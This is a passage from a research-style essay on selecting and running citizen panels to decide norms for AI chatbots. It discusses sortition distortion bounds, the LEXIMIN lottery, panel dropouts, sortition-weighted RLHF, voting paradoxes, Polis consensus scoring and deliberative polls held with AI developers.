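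members. For 95 per cent confidence, that is 21 members for four units and 51 for three. An option within three units can cost the population at most four times the minimum. The required size grows steeply as T approaches 2, and at two units no panel size is enough. The reason is that some populations divide almost evenly between two opposite options. The average person is then half the gap away from the slightly better one, so the other is two units off, and a panel will choose it nearly half the time. In such a population the mistake costs very little.

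An organiser who knows something about the population can also rule out the worst panels. Soroush Ebadian and Evi Micha's method, Fair Greedy Capture, starts from a map of how similar people are. It grows a circle around every person at the same speed until one circle contains n/k people, where n is the size of the population and k is the number of seats. It draws one of them at random for the panel, sets the rest of that group aside, and continues with the people who remain. A final draw fills any empty seats so that everyone has the same overall chance of being selected. Every group of n/k similar people therefore gets about one seat, as a parliamentary constituency does.

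Caragiannis and colleagues prove that, for panels of three or more, no panel this method can produce has a distortion above 127. That bound is very weak, but it holds for a population of any size, whereas the distortion of the worst panel a plain lottery can produce grows with the population. The true limit may be much lower, since they have only shown that it cannot be below about 5.

They also compared the two methods using survey records of 32,561 Americans from 1994 and 2,498 Austrians from 2018. They measured the distance between people by traits such as sex and education, weighted at random, and had each simulated panel pick the person in the data who was closest to its members. Average distortion fell quickly towards 1 under both methods, and Fair Greedy Capture had the lower average once panels had more than two members. The plain lottery did worst in the American data, where about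 8 per cent of people had identical traits and some panels included too few of them. The experiment relies on the assumption that people with similar traits want similar things, as does the method itself when an organiser has only demographic data, but two nurses of the same age and education can want opposite things from a chatbot.

Giving everyone an equal chance of a seat does not by itself prevent bad panels. Suppose half the population wants a strict rule and half wants a lenient one, and the organiser tosses a coin to decide which half becomes the panel. Everyone has a 50 per cent chance of a seat and the panel contains half the population, but distortion can still be close to 2.

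### Elections among the people represented

The fixed choice with a distortion of up to 5 is made without asking the population whom it wants. Elections take those preferences into account, and how well they do depends heavily on who stands. Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe (2017), in *Of the People*, give a simple example on a scale from −1 to 1. Just under half of the voters are at −1, and just over half are slightly to the right of 0. One candidate is at −1 and the other at 1. The voters near the centre are slightly closer to the candidate at 1, who wins. The winner is on average 1.5 units from the voters and the loser 0.5 units, so the distortion is 3.

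A candidate at 1 represents nobody in this population. If the two candidates are random voters, the expected distortion on a line is at most 4 − 2√2, or about 1.17. In spaces with more dimensions, the worst case is between 1.5 and just under 2. Drawing both candidates at random from a different population, such as a professional political class, raises the limit to 2. These figures are not directly comparable with those for lotteries, because Cheng and colleagues compare the winner with the better of the two candidates rather than the best option overall, so an election between two equally bad candidates has a distortion of 1.

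With more candidates, the voting rule matters too. *On the Distortion of Voting with Multiple Representative Candidates* (2017) studies elections whose candidates are drawn at random from the voters. When each voter names only a favourite, distortion can grow in proportion to the number of candidates. The Borda count, which gives candidates points for their place in each voter's ranking, does better.

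One setting clearly favours a single elected representative. Cembrano and Shahkarami (2025), in *Metric Distortion in Peer Selection*, study groups that elect some of their own members and whose views fall on a line, for example from strictest to most lenient. The members' rankings of one another are enough to reconstruct their order along the line. The person in the middle has the smallest total distance to everyone else, so electing that person achieves a distortion of 1, which a random panel can only approach. For a committee of k, choosing the k people in the middle gives a distortion between 1 and 2. Distortion here is based on people's distance from the committee's members, not from its decisions. The results also depend on how people judge a committee. If each person cares only about the member closest to them, no rule based on rankings can limit distortion for committees of two or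 more.

Disagreements about model norms are unlikely to fit on a single spectrum. Someone may want a lenient rule on sexual fiction and a strict one on political persuasion, and there may be no one in the middle on both. For elections in general, Cembrano and Shahkarami report that the lowest distortion a voting rule can guarantee is 3 if it uses only rankings and no randomness. Random dictatorship has about the same distortion, but only on average rather than in every election. Randomized voting rules have so far lowered the guarantee to 2.753.

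### Norms with many independent parts

A panel asked to review a document like OpenAI's Model Spec has to decide on each of its many rules. Whether this requires a larger panel depends on how many people care about each rule.

Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2020), in *Representative Committees of Peers*, consider a random committee that settles a series of yes-or-no questions by majority vote. They count the questions on which the committee decides against each person, then add these counts across the population. In the worst case, this total is almost 2 times the minimum possible with one member and 1.316 times with three. With k members, the ratio is at most about 1 + 3.64/√k, or 1.36 for a hundred members and 1.12 for a thousand. The number of questions doesn't affect these bounds. The total is a sum over questions, so the overall ratio can't be worse than the ratio on the worst question.

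Giving more weight to members who resemble more of the population works very well for a single question but can make the result worse when there are many. If each person's weight goes to the member closest to them, a three-member committee deciding one question achieves a ratio of 1.037 instead of 1.316, because it errs only when nobody from the majority side is on it. With many questions, one small cluster of members may be the closest match for nearly everyone and receive nearly all the weight, even though most people disagree with them on a lot. The ratio can then stay at 1.125 or more however large the committee is.

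Meir and colleagues also prove that, when the number of questions is unlimited, no method of choosing and weighting members by their similarity to the population has a better worst case than the plain lottery. In their worst case, everyone is equally unlike everyone else, so knowing how similar people are doesn't help in choosing members. Real populations have clusters of similar people, which is presumably why Fair Greedy Capture did better than the lottery in the survey data.

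They also show that population size matters once recruitment costs money. Adding a member reduces the expected error by the same proportion in a town as in a country, but more people benefit in the country. If each member costs the same to consult, the best panel size is proportional to the population raised to the power of two-thirds, so a model that affects a thousand times as many people would justify a panel a hundred times as large.

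Brustle and colleagues find, however, that a panel dividing a budget among m projects must grow with the number of projects. To bring the expected cost within ε of the minimum, where each person's cost runs from 0 to 1, the panel's size must be of order m/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor, so ten times as many projects need about ten times as many members. No procedure for turning the members' preferences into a budget avoids this growth. The same bound applies, with t in place of m, to a single choice that can vary in t independent ways. The number of options can then be infinite, provided they vary in only a few ways, such as how strict a rule is and how many users it covers.

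The results for budgets and yes-or-no questions differ because they assume people care about different numbers of decisions. In the hardest budgets that Brustle and colleagues construct, each person cares about only one project. If a document had 40 rules of this kind, a panel of 100 would include two or three people with a stake in each rule, and the result on each would be little better than a coin toss. In the yes-or-no model, everyone has a stake in every question, so all 100 members contribute to every answer. Norms for AI models probably lie between these extremes. Many people have a view on political persuasion, but far fewer would be affected by a rule on describing faces to blind users.

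The formula for a choice among m options gives similar growth in panel size if the panel has to approve a whole document at once. Twenty yes-or-no rules can combine in about a million ways, but the formula depends on the logarithm of that number, which is proportional to the number of rules. To keep distortion below 1.5, the formula gives 318 members for one rule, about 980 for twenty and 3,750 for a hundred. If each person's dissatisfaction with the document is the sum of their dissatisfaction with each rule, the bound for yes-or-no questions gives 53 members for any number of rules. A developer could find out which case is closer to reality by surveying people on how much they care about each part of the document.

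Brustle and colleagues also drop the assumption that the panel finds the best decision for its own members. If the decision's cost to the members is 20 per cent above the minimum possible for them, its expected cost to the population is at most 20 per cent above the population's minimum, plus the sampling error.

Fairness to groups also carries over from a large enough panel to the population. If no group on the panel could take its proportional share of the budget and spend it so that all its members were better off, the same is probably true of groups in the population, once the margin ε is subtracted from each group's share. This guarantee protects a 2 per cent minority only if ε is below 0.02. At that margin, 1/ε² is 2,500, before multiplying by the number of projects. Developers are unlikely to convene a citizen panel that large, so a small minority with a stake in one rule needs some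 other way to be heard.

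## How members are selected and how a panel becomes unrepresentative

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, estimate that 2 to 5 per cent of people invited to a citizen panel usually volunteer. These volunteers differ from the people who decline or ignore the invitation, so organisers have to select among them to build a panel that resembles the population.

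### From a population to a panel

An organiser first decides whose views the panel should reflect, which is easy for a town's transport plan but hard for a chatbot. An AI developer can easily reach its own customers, but a customer list leaves out people affected by someone else's use of the model, such as a tenant whose landlord uses it. A national address list probably includes the tenant but leaves out everyone the model affects in other countries.

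The next step is to invite a random sample of that population. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits panels, sent letters to 30,000 random households for Climate Assembly UK, which advised parliamentary committees in 2020 on reaching net-zero emissions. Anyone aged 16 or over in those households could volunteer. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, estimate that the letters reached about 60,000 eligible people. Their data contain 1,715 volunteers, or about 2.9 per cent of those people. Dividing by the number of letters instead gives 5.7 per cent, so response rates from different panels are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

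The pool of volunteers in this case had far too many highly educated people, too many older people and slightly too many men. Organisers correct such imbalances with quotas, which set a minimum and a maximum number of seats for each category. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-member panel for Wisconsin. Its quotas might require 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, and also 30 to 36 members with a college degree. A lottery then picks a panel that satisfies every quota. Months often pass before the first meeting, and the organiser has to replace members who drop out in the meantime.

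### How LEXIMIN draws the lottery

If graduates volunteer more readily than other people, each graduate in the pool must have a smaller chance of a seat for the panel to meet its quotas. Some inequality among volunteers is therefore unavoidable, but older selection software produced much more than necessary. It filled the panel one person at a time, choosing at random among volunteers who seemed unlikely to cause a quota problem later. This usually produced a valid panel but did not control each volunteer's chance of selection. LEXIMIN, the algorithm that Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues introduced, controls those chances directly.

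Suppose seven people volunteer for a panel of two. Ana, Ben and Cem are young graduates, Dora and Emil are older people without degrees, Fay is an older graduate, and Gus is young and has no degree. The quotas require one young and one older member, and one graduate and one non-graduate. Fay can therefore serve only with Gus, while each of the three young graduates can serve with Dora or Emil, which makes seven valid panels. If the organiser picks one of these panels at random, Fay and Gus each have a 14 per cent chance of serving, while Dora and Emil each have a 43 per cent chance.

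LEXIMIN starts by making the lowest chance as high as possible. The four graduates compete for one seat, so they can't all have a chance above 25 per cent, and the best lottery gives each of them 25. Gus serves whenever Fay does, so he also gets 25 per cent. Dora and Emil share the remaining 75 per cent. The first step would allow one of them to have 50 per cent and the other 25, because the lowest chance would still be 25. LEXIMIN then raises the next-lowest chance as far as it can, which gives Dora and Emil 37.5 per cent each. In a larger pool, it keeps raising the next-lowest chance in the same way.

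A real pool has far too many valid panels to list, so LEXIMIN starts with a few and finds the fairest lottery over those. It then searches for the panel that would improve the lottery most, adds it, and repeats until no new panel would help. Finally, it draws one panel from the lottery.

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, the Sortition Foundation's earlier algorithm, on data from ten real assemblies. In one assembly, 321 people volunteered for 30 seats, so an equal lottery would have given each person a 9.3 per cent chance. LEGACY gave at least one volunteer a chance of no more than 0.03 per cent, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 4.7 per cent. In nine of the ten assemblies, LEGACY gave some volunteers almost no chance. These volunteers tended to have several traits that were overrepresented in the pool, such as being both older and a graduate when the pool had too many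 of each.

Such people are more likely to volunteer, which could in principle make up for their lower chance in the lottery. But in the typical assembly, the volunteer least likely to be picked had less than a hundredth of the average chance. To make up for that, people like them would have to volunteer at over a hundred times the average rate, which is impossible when that rate is 2 per cent or more.

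The lottery can also be public. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers converted LEXIMIN's result into 1,000 numbered panels and drew three digits from lottery machines. Each volunteer could see beforehand how many of the 1,000 panels included them.

LEXIMIN makes selection chances more equal among volunteers, whereas the 2020 method of Flanigan and colleagues aims to make them equal across the whole population. If someone of a certain age, region and education volunteers with probability q, the method gives that person a chance of selection from the pool proportional to 1/q, so people who are less likely to volunteer have a higher chance of selection once they do. Organisers know nothing about the people who never reply, so the method estimates q by comparing the pool with a general population survey.

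In a simulation of the British case, this method gave everyone nearly the same overall chance of a seat, while the Sortition Foundation's earlier algorithm gave some people less than half an equal chance and others 1.3 times an equal chance. However, the simulated people volunteered at exactly the estimated rates. Real people also differ in ways that age and education do not capture.

### Why a larger panel keeps the skew

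Suppose 45 per cent of a population support letting AI models write sexually explicit fiction for adults, and 55 per cent oppose it. When invited to join a panel, 4 per cent of supporters and 2.5 per cent of opponents accept. Out of 10,000 people invited, 180 supporters and about 138 opponents volunteer. Supporters are a minority of the population but make up about 57 per cent of the volunteers, and sending more invitations would not change that percentage.

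Drawing a larger panel from this pool makes the result worse. A random panel of 11 has a majority of supporters 68 per cent of the time. With 101 members this rises to 91 per cent, and with 1,001 the panel almost always backs the option that most people oppose. Sampling error shrinks as the panel grows, so a larger panel more closely matches a pool that does not represent the population.

Quotas can fix this completely if the traits they cover explain why supporters volunteer more. Suppose 40 per cent of the population are graduates, of whom three-quarters support the rule, while only a quarter of non-graduates do. Overall support is then 45 per cent, as before. Suppose also that graduates accept invitations about 5 per cent of the time and non-graduates about 1.9 per cent, whatever they think of the rule. This produces the same acceptance rates for supporters and opponents as in the original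 example, and the same skewed pool. But once a quota gives graduates 40 per cent of the seats, expected support on the panel is

0.40 × 75% + 0.60 × 25% = 45%

The same quota doesn't help if support is 45 per cent among both graduates and non-graduates, and supporters in both groups like the idea of the panel more. Volunteers from each group are then 57 per cent supporters, so the panel will be about 57 per cent supporters even though its mix of graduates and non-graduates matches the population's. In general, quotas work if the volunteers in each category have the same views as the people in that category who didn't volunteer. The organiser can't confirm this by checking that the panel meets its quotas.

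A more direct solution is to set quotas for the attitudes themselves. To do this, the organiser needs a reliable survey of how common each attitude is in the population, and volunteers who report their own attitudes honestly. The organiser also needs enough volunteers with unpopular views, or with views that make them unlikely to volunteer.

### Attitude gaps in climate assemblies

Climate Assembly UK used a quota on attitude, asking volunteers how concerned they were about climate change. People who were "not at all concerned" should have had 6.5 of the 110 seats, but Flanigan and colleagues found only four of them in the pool, so no lottery could have filled the quota. At the same response rate, the organisers would have had to send about 49,000 letters to expect 6.5 such volunteers, and all of them would have had to serve.

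This shortage is hard to see in the assembly's own figures because they combine people who were "not at all" concerned with those who were "not very" concerned. Climate Assembly UK reported that together the two groups had three more seats than their share of the population, so mildly unconcerned members had made up for the missing sceptics. The two groups might well vote the same way on a carbon tax, but they would bring different arguments to the discussion.

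There is a similar gap in political allegiance. According to *Are local Climate Assemblies politically representative of the macro-public they represent*, Conservative voters made up a significantly smaller share of an assembly in Herefordshire, in the west of England, than of the local population. Conservatives also volunteered less often than supporters of left-leaning parties for three later panels on climate. Because the gap already existed among the volunteers, the organisers could not have removed it by changing the lottery unless they took party into account.

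These examples all concern climate change, so they don't show which way a panel on AI model norms would lean. An invitation from an AI company might attract people who enjoy using its chatbot, or people who are angry with the company. Before setting quotas, a developer could find out by asking volunteers a few questions from an existing public survey about AI.

### Dropouts and their replacements

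A panel can meet every quota on the day of the lottery but no longer meet them all by the first meeting, because some members drop out. Assos and colleagues examined records from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, members of racial minorities, people with less secure housing and those with the least education dropped out disproportionately often. The likely reasons include illness, childcare that falls through, a last-minute work shift and transport problems, all of which are harder to overcome with little money. Many people in these groups were also less likely to volunteer.

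Organisers usually can't recruit a replacement in the final days, so they keep alternates on standby. Some select a duplicate panel and pay its members to attend on the first day. Others add members from groups whose members are likely to drop out. Climate Assembly UK gave slightly too many seats to such groups, including people from Northern Ireland, and replaced people who withdrew before the first weekend with the closest match in the pool. Of its 110 members, 108 attended.

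Replacing each departing member with the closest match can go wrong when several people leave. Suppose a panel loses a young graduate and an older person without a degree, and the only alternates are older graduates and young people without degrees. Each alternate matches each missing member on exactly one trait, so an organiser who picks replacements one at a time may choose two older graduates, which leaves the panel short of young people and non-graduates. Choosing one alternate of each kind would have restored both the age and education quotas.

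Assos and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing all the alternates together. They use data from past assemblies to estimate how likely each member is to drop out, then simulate 300 possible sets of dropouts. Their algorithm picks the group of alternates whose best available replacements would, on average across those sets, bring the panel closest to its quotas.

In simulations of three US assemblies, when the algorithm was given the true dropout probabilities, it needed only half as many alternates as seats to do as well as an organiser who could choose replacements from the whole pool after seeing who had left. When tested on the people who actually dropped out of those assemblies, the algorithm did best in only one. In the other two, a version that assumed everyone was equally likely to leave did better, though one of those assemblies lost only a single member. The estimated dropout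 probabilities were poor for both, partly because few past assemblies had recorded the same traits.

Even the version without estimates did better than the usual approaches, which suggests that choosing alternates as a group matters more than predicting exactly who will leave. However, the algorithm makes selection less fair because it chooses alternates without a lottery, giving only some volunteers a second route onto the panel. Assos and colleagues suggest choosing at random among groups of alternates that are about equally good.

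### Applying sortition to the people who train models

A developer can apply the same selection methods to the raters whose choices train a chatbot. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested this approach, which they call DemPO. They used PRISM, a public dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. It contains conversations in which people scored answers from several chatbots, along with those people's age, religion and other traits, which public datasets of this kind rarely include.

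After removing people who gave no usable ratings, Sana and colleagues had 1,394 raters and 57,750 comparisons between a better and a worse answer. They set quotas to match US adults on seven traits: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each group's share of the panel could differ from its share of the population by at most a tenth of its population share. The largest panel that could satisfy all the quotas had 145 members. LEXIMIN produced a lottery over such panels, and they drew one.

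They then trained models in two ways. One used only the 5,737 comparisons from the 145 panel members, with each member counting equally. The other used all the raters but weighted each by their chance of winning a panel seat in the lottery. If the seven volunteers in the earlier example were raters, Dora's 37.5 per cent chance would make her preferences count one and a half times as much as Ana's.

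A short proof links the two methods:

1. Let Lᵢ be the model's average error in predicting rater i's choices. Training on a panel of k members minimises the sum of its members' errors divided by k.
2. Rater i is on the panel with probability πᵢ. Averaged over every panel the lottery could draw, the quantity that training minimises is therefore (1/k) × Σ πᵢLᵢ, where the sum covers all raters.
3. Every panel has k members, so the probabilities πᵢ add up to k. This makes the expression in step 2 a weighted average of all the raters' errors, with their selection chances as weights, which is exactly what the second method minimises.

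Reweighting thus averages over all possible panels at once and doesn't throw away any rater who had a chance of selection.

The researchers tested the results against a 75-clause constitution that about 1,000 US adults had shaped for an earlier project. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each clause. It then ranked the trained models' answers to each of the 3,000 questions five times, in random order, by how well they fitted the constitution. For the largest model, training on the panel produced a better answer than unweighted training on everyone in 61.8 per cent of comparisons. Training on everyone with reweighting did so in only 52.0 per cent, where 50 would mean no difference. Both results are statistically significant, and the methods ranked in the same order for all three model sizes.

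The 52.0 per cent is hard to attribute entirely to better representation, because the reweighted version also gave each rater a fixed total weight, while unweighted training gave more influence to people who had rated more answers. Some of the small gain may come from that change rather than from the quotas.

The panel's larger advantage is also puzzling, because the proof shows that the two methods minimise the same thing on average. The advantage may be due to chance in who was selected for the single panel, which the reported margins of error do not cover because they reflect only variation in the rankings. Repetition may matter too, because all the models trained for the same number of steps, which meant two passes through the full dataset but about 20 through the panel's much smaller one. Sana and colleagues shortened the panel's training until its model had changed about as much as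 the others, and the order stayed the same, but this still left about 12 passes. A comparison with 145 raters chosen without quotas would have helped separate the effect of representation from that of a small dataset.

It is also unclear whom the panel represented. The quotas were American, but only 56 of the 145 members were in the United States, and another 27 were in the United Kingdom. A retired British Anglican could fill a seat meant for an American Protestant of the same age. The researchers also trained a model on 230 raters whom PRISM marks as representative of the US, and the panel's model beat that model 57.6 per cent of the time. If the test mainly measured closeness to American values, the model trained on the more American group should have done better.

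All the models were versions of Llama with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. A single AI model both wrote the questions and judged the answers. It ranked the answers to each question five times, and its rankings mostly agreed. This shows that the judge was consistent, but not that Americans would have ranked the answers the same way.

### Conditions under which selection fails

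An organiser can check for most of the failures in this process, some of them before the lottery takes place:

- **The invitation list leaves out people the decision affects.** Write down the main affected groups, including people who don't use the model, and ask whether a typical member of each could have received an invitation.
- **People volunteer because of their views.** Put questions from a recent population survey to every volunteer, and compare the answers within each quota category. A gap among graduates or among pensioners will survive a quota on education or age.
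- **A broad category hides a missing group.** Compare the panel with the population on the original survey answers, before merging any of them. "Not at all concerned" and "not very concerned" should have separate rows.
- **Too few people from a group volunteer.** Count the volunteers in each category before the lottery. If there are fewer than the quota requires, or barely enough, send more invitations.
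- **Each quota is right, but a combination of traits is missing.** A panel can have enough women and enough young people but no young women. Tabulate traits in pairs and look for empty cells that should contain several members.
- **The lottery virtually excludes some volunteers.** Calculate everyone's chance of selection, and publish the lowest next to the chance they would have in an equal lottery.
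- **Members with less money or free time drop out.** Recount the quotas at the first meeting and again before the final vote, and record who left and why.
- **Members stand in for people in another population.** Count how many panel members actually belong to the population that the quotas describe. For the DemPO panel, the answer was 39 per cent.

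## How a panel reaches a collective view

A panel has to turn its members' opinions into one report. Organisers can collect each member's judgment separately and combine the answers by a fixed rule, as in a survey or secret ballot. Or the members can deliberate, giving one another reasons and sometimes changing their minds before the panel reports. Most panels deliberate first and then vote, so they can have the problems of both methods.

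### Majorities that contradict themselves

Suppose a panel agrees that a model should answer a request if it is lawful and answering adds no risk, and should refuse otherwise. Three members then judge a question about opening a locked filing cabinet.

| Member | The request is lawful | Answering adds no risk | The model should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Igor | Yes | No | No |
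| Joy | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each member's answers are consistent, the majority's are not, because the panel finds that the case meets both conditions and that the model should refuse anyway. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit called this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that changing the voting rule doesn't remove it. No rule can always produce a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts any consistent set of individual judgments, counts all members equally, and settles every question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question.

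Adding members doesn't help either. If 60 per cent of a large panel accept each condition, and accepting one makes a member no more likely to accept the other, only 36 per cent accept both. Support for each condition has to exceed about 71 per cent before most members accept the conclusion, or about 79 per cent if there are three conditions.

One solution is for the panel to vote only on the conditions and derive the conclusion from them. The model then answers the question about the cabinet, although two of the three members think it should refuse. This method also gives members a reason to misreport their views. Igor believes the request is lawful but risky. If he votes that it is unlawful, the first condition fails 2 to 1 and he gets the refusal he wants.

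The other repair is to vote only on the conclusion. The panel then refuses, as most members wish, but it has no shared reason for refusing, because Igor objects to the risk and Joy to the illegality. Whoever drafts the rule won't know what to write for the next case. If the law changed and Joy no longer objected, a majority would favour answering, but a rule that only required refusal would not change.

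Voting on conditions works better when the conditions have right answers. If both conditions are met, and each of 101 members has a 60 per cent chance of judging each one correctly, with all judgements independent, the majority gets both right about 96 per cent of the time. A vote on the conclusion nearly always goes wrong, because only 36 per cent of members can be expected to accept both conditions. But if the conditions are matters of taste or value, deriving the conclusion from those votes means reporting something that most members reject. Either way, the organiser should choose the method before seeing the votes, because the choice can decide the result.

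### A score that every group can sink

Participants in Polis, an open-source tool for large online consultations, submit short statements and vote on other people's instead of talking to each other. The software sorts participants into opinion groups, which The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* defines as subsets of participants who tend to agree with each other. It then ranks the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only if every opinion group tends to agree with a statement.

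To calculate it, The Computational Democracy Project estimates the chance that a random member of each group would agree, and multiplies the estimates together:

score = product over all groups of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate cautious when there are few votes. If nobody in a group has voted on a statement, the group's estimate is 1/2. If three members have voted and all agree, it is 4/5 rather than 1.

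Leaving out that small correction, if 90 per cent of each of two groups agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If 98 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second agree with another statement, it scores 0.98 × 0.30 = 0.29. When the first group contains 95 per cent of the participants, the lower-scoring statement is more popular, with the support of almost 95 per cent of all participants compared with 90 per cent for the other.

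The score also falls as the number of groups grows. With five groups that each agree at a rate of 0.9, it is 0.59, although 90 per cent of all participants support the statement. An organiser who accepted everything above 0.6 would keep a statement with this level of agreement in a consultation with two groups but drop it in one with five. Taking the nth root of the score, where n is the number of groups, makes scores comparable. In this example, the fifth root of 0.59 is 0.9.

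Every group counts equally, however small it is. Chorus Labs' *Groups and consensus* presents this as an advantage of a similar tool, because smaller groups are heard too. Equal weighting also gives small groups something close to a veto. If all ten members of a group vote against a statement, the group's estimated agreement is 1/12, so the score can't rise above about 0.083 even if thousands of other participants agree. When a statement fails this way, the developer's existing rule usually stays in force, which may suit one group much better than the others.

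Only the groups that the software finds have a veto, and these may not be the groups that a rule affects. Blind users who want a model to describe faces probably vote like everyone else on most other statements, so the software is unlikely to put them in a group of their own, and their votes on faces are outnumbered within larger groups. Ten people who coordinate their votes on everything are more likely to form a separate group.

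Vague statements do well under this score. "The model should treat people with respect" could win 95 per cent approval in every group, partly because each group can interpret it in its own way. A rule on whether the model may write explicit fiction for adults will divide the groups, so it ranks low even though a developer needs guidance on it much more. This problem matters for model norms because Anthropic used the score in 2023 to choose public statements for an experimental constitution. *Computing Consensus* (2026), a study of the organisation behind Polis, argues that technologists who claim to save democracy with such tools are also producing a particular idea of what democracy is. Multiplying the groups' approval rates assumes one such idea, that a good statement is one no group objects to.

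### Lists that leave fewer people out

A panel that reports several statements can try to include something for every sizeable group, without needing everyone to accept each statement. Social choice theorists call a formal version of this aim justified representation. Suppose 100 people choose a list of five statements. Whenever 20 of them all agree with the same statement, at least one of those 20 must agree with something on the list. In general, the condition covers any such group that makes up at least 1/k of the participants, where k is the length of the list.

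This guarantee is weak because a couple of very popular statements may satisfy it, leaving the rest of the list unconstrained. A stricter version, balanced justified representation, assigns each participant to one statement so that every statement represents about the same number of people. Neither version protects a 2 per cent minority unless the list has at least 50 statements.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares these rules with several others, using Americans' answers to questions about protest, along with votes on those answers. Each participant voted on only a few answers, and software estimated their other votes. For each rule, the researchers counted the people who agreed with none of the selected statements.

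On the two most divisive questions, picking the most popular statements left about as many people unrepresented as picking at random, and sometimes more. This may be because the popular statements mostly share the same supporters. A bridging rule, which ranks each statement by its lowest approval in any political group, left fewer people unrepresented. It resembles group-aware consensus. The rules based on justified representation generally left the fewest people out when the list was very short. On somewhat longer lists, choosing statements for variety could work better than the standard versions of those rules.

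Proportional lists sacrificed little agreement. The best statement on them had about as much support across political groups as the best one chosen by popularity, though less than the best one chosen by the bridging rule. Hafid and colleagues found similar patterns in data from a virtual citizens' assembly in the UK. But they applied the rules to votes already cast, so their study can't show how a panel would have reacted to the different lists.

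### Opinion polls with a weekend of discussion

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which combines group discussion with a count of individual opinions. Organisers survey a sample of the public, give its members balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues and question experts, and then survey them again. Members do not have to agree on a text. A control group takes both surveys without joining the discussion, which helps organisers separate the effects of the discussion from those of the news.

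In October 2023, Stanford University and Meta held a community forum on how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 people in control groups. Over a weekend, participants discussed 38 proposals in small video groups, alternating with sessions where experts answered the groups' questions. Participants from each country deliberated separately.

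The participants rated 36 items in both surveys. One was a proposal to let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them, and opposition to it grew in all four countries. The table's last two columns concern the average support rating, and a minus sign means support fell.

| Country | Opposed before | Opposed after | Change in rating | Change beyond control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
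| Brazil | 43% | 57% | −1.06 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 49% | 62% | −0.91 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 36% | 47% | −0.70 | −0.49 |
| United States | 36% | 52% | −0.97 | −0.60 |

In Germany, the control group showed about half of the same fall, and the rest was not statistically significant. Before-and-after figures alone would therefore have exaggerated the effect of the discussion.

Of the 36 items, ratings shifted significantly more than in the control group on seven in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. That is 30 out of 144 comparisons, where chance would produce about seven. Discussion evidently had some effect, but most opinions didn't move measurably.

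Hearing the arguments sometimes moved opinion in opposite directions in different countries. Support for having chatbots draw on the perspectives of international organisations, even when these conflict with local ones, fell from 70 to 62 per cent in Brazil and rose from 47 to 55 per cent in Spain. Both shifts were significantly larger than the control groups'. A developer therefore can't assume that one country's panel speaks for another's.

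The share of participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate also rose, by 7 percentage points in Brazil and by 16 to 21 points in the other countries.

The comparison is weaker than a clean experiment because only 39 per cent of the people invited to deliberate took part, while 74 per cent of the control group completed the second survey. The two groups also differed beforehand on some questions. In Germany, support for letting informed users have any relationship they like with a chatbot averaged 3.8 among participants and 4.8 in the control group. Participants could question the experts, but they rated a fixed set of proposals, so the organisers largely controlled which norms were open for discussion.

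Stanford has run several more polls on AI since then. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes one with about 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The newest, on AI wearables, had 319 American participants, according to a report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026). The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers an October 2025 poll with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The Colorado sample is small enough that its percentages have a margin of error of about 14 points.

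The forum with the widest industry support took place in November 2025, when 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to these uses if the agent needed the user's approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them rather than guessing from their location or language. Such answers are easier for a drafter to use than a yes or no because they state the condition under which people would accept a rule.

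Discussion can also make a final vote more coherent. When people rank three or more options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no clear winner. This can't happen if everyone sees the options along the same line, say from strict to lenient, and prefers those closer to their own position. List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013) found that deliberative polls bring people's rankings closer to this pattern, especially on issues the public has thought little about. Members agreed more on what the choice was about, but generally not on which option was best. Most questions about model norms are unfamiliar enough for this finding to apply.

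### Talkative members and like-minded groups

Discussion can distort a panel's view as well as inform it. Some members talk far more than others, as the administrators did on the health-centre board with only one patient. In an experiment with five-person groups by Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012), women generally spoke less than men. The gap disappeared in groups with few women that had to decide unanimously, and in groups with many women that decided by majority. An organiser who expects a minority to stay quiet could therefore require unanimity in small groups, though a single stubborn member could then block any result.

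Members may also adopt the group's view to avoid standing out. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, list peer pressure among the obstacles to good online discussion, along with designs that let a few people post without limit. If members write down their opinions before anyone speaks and vote in secret at the end, organizers can measure how far the group has moved, and members have less reason to pretend to agree.

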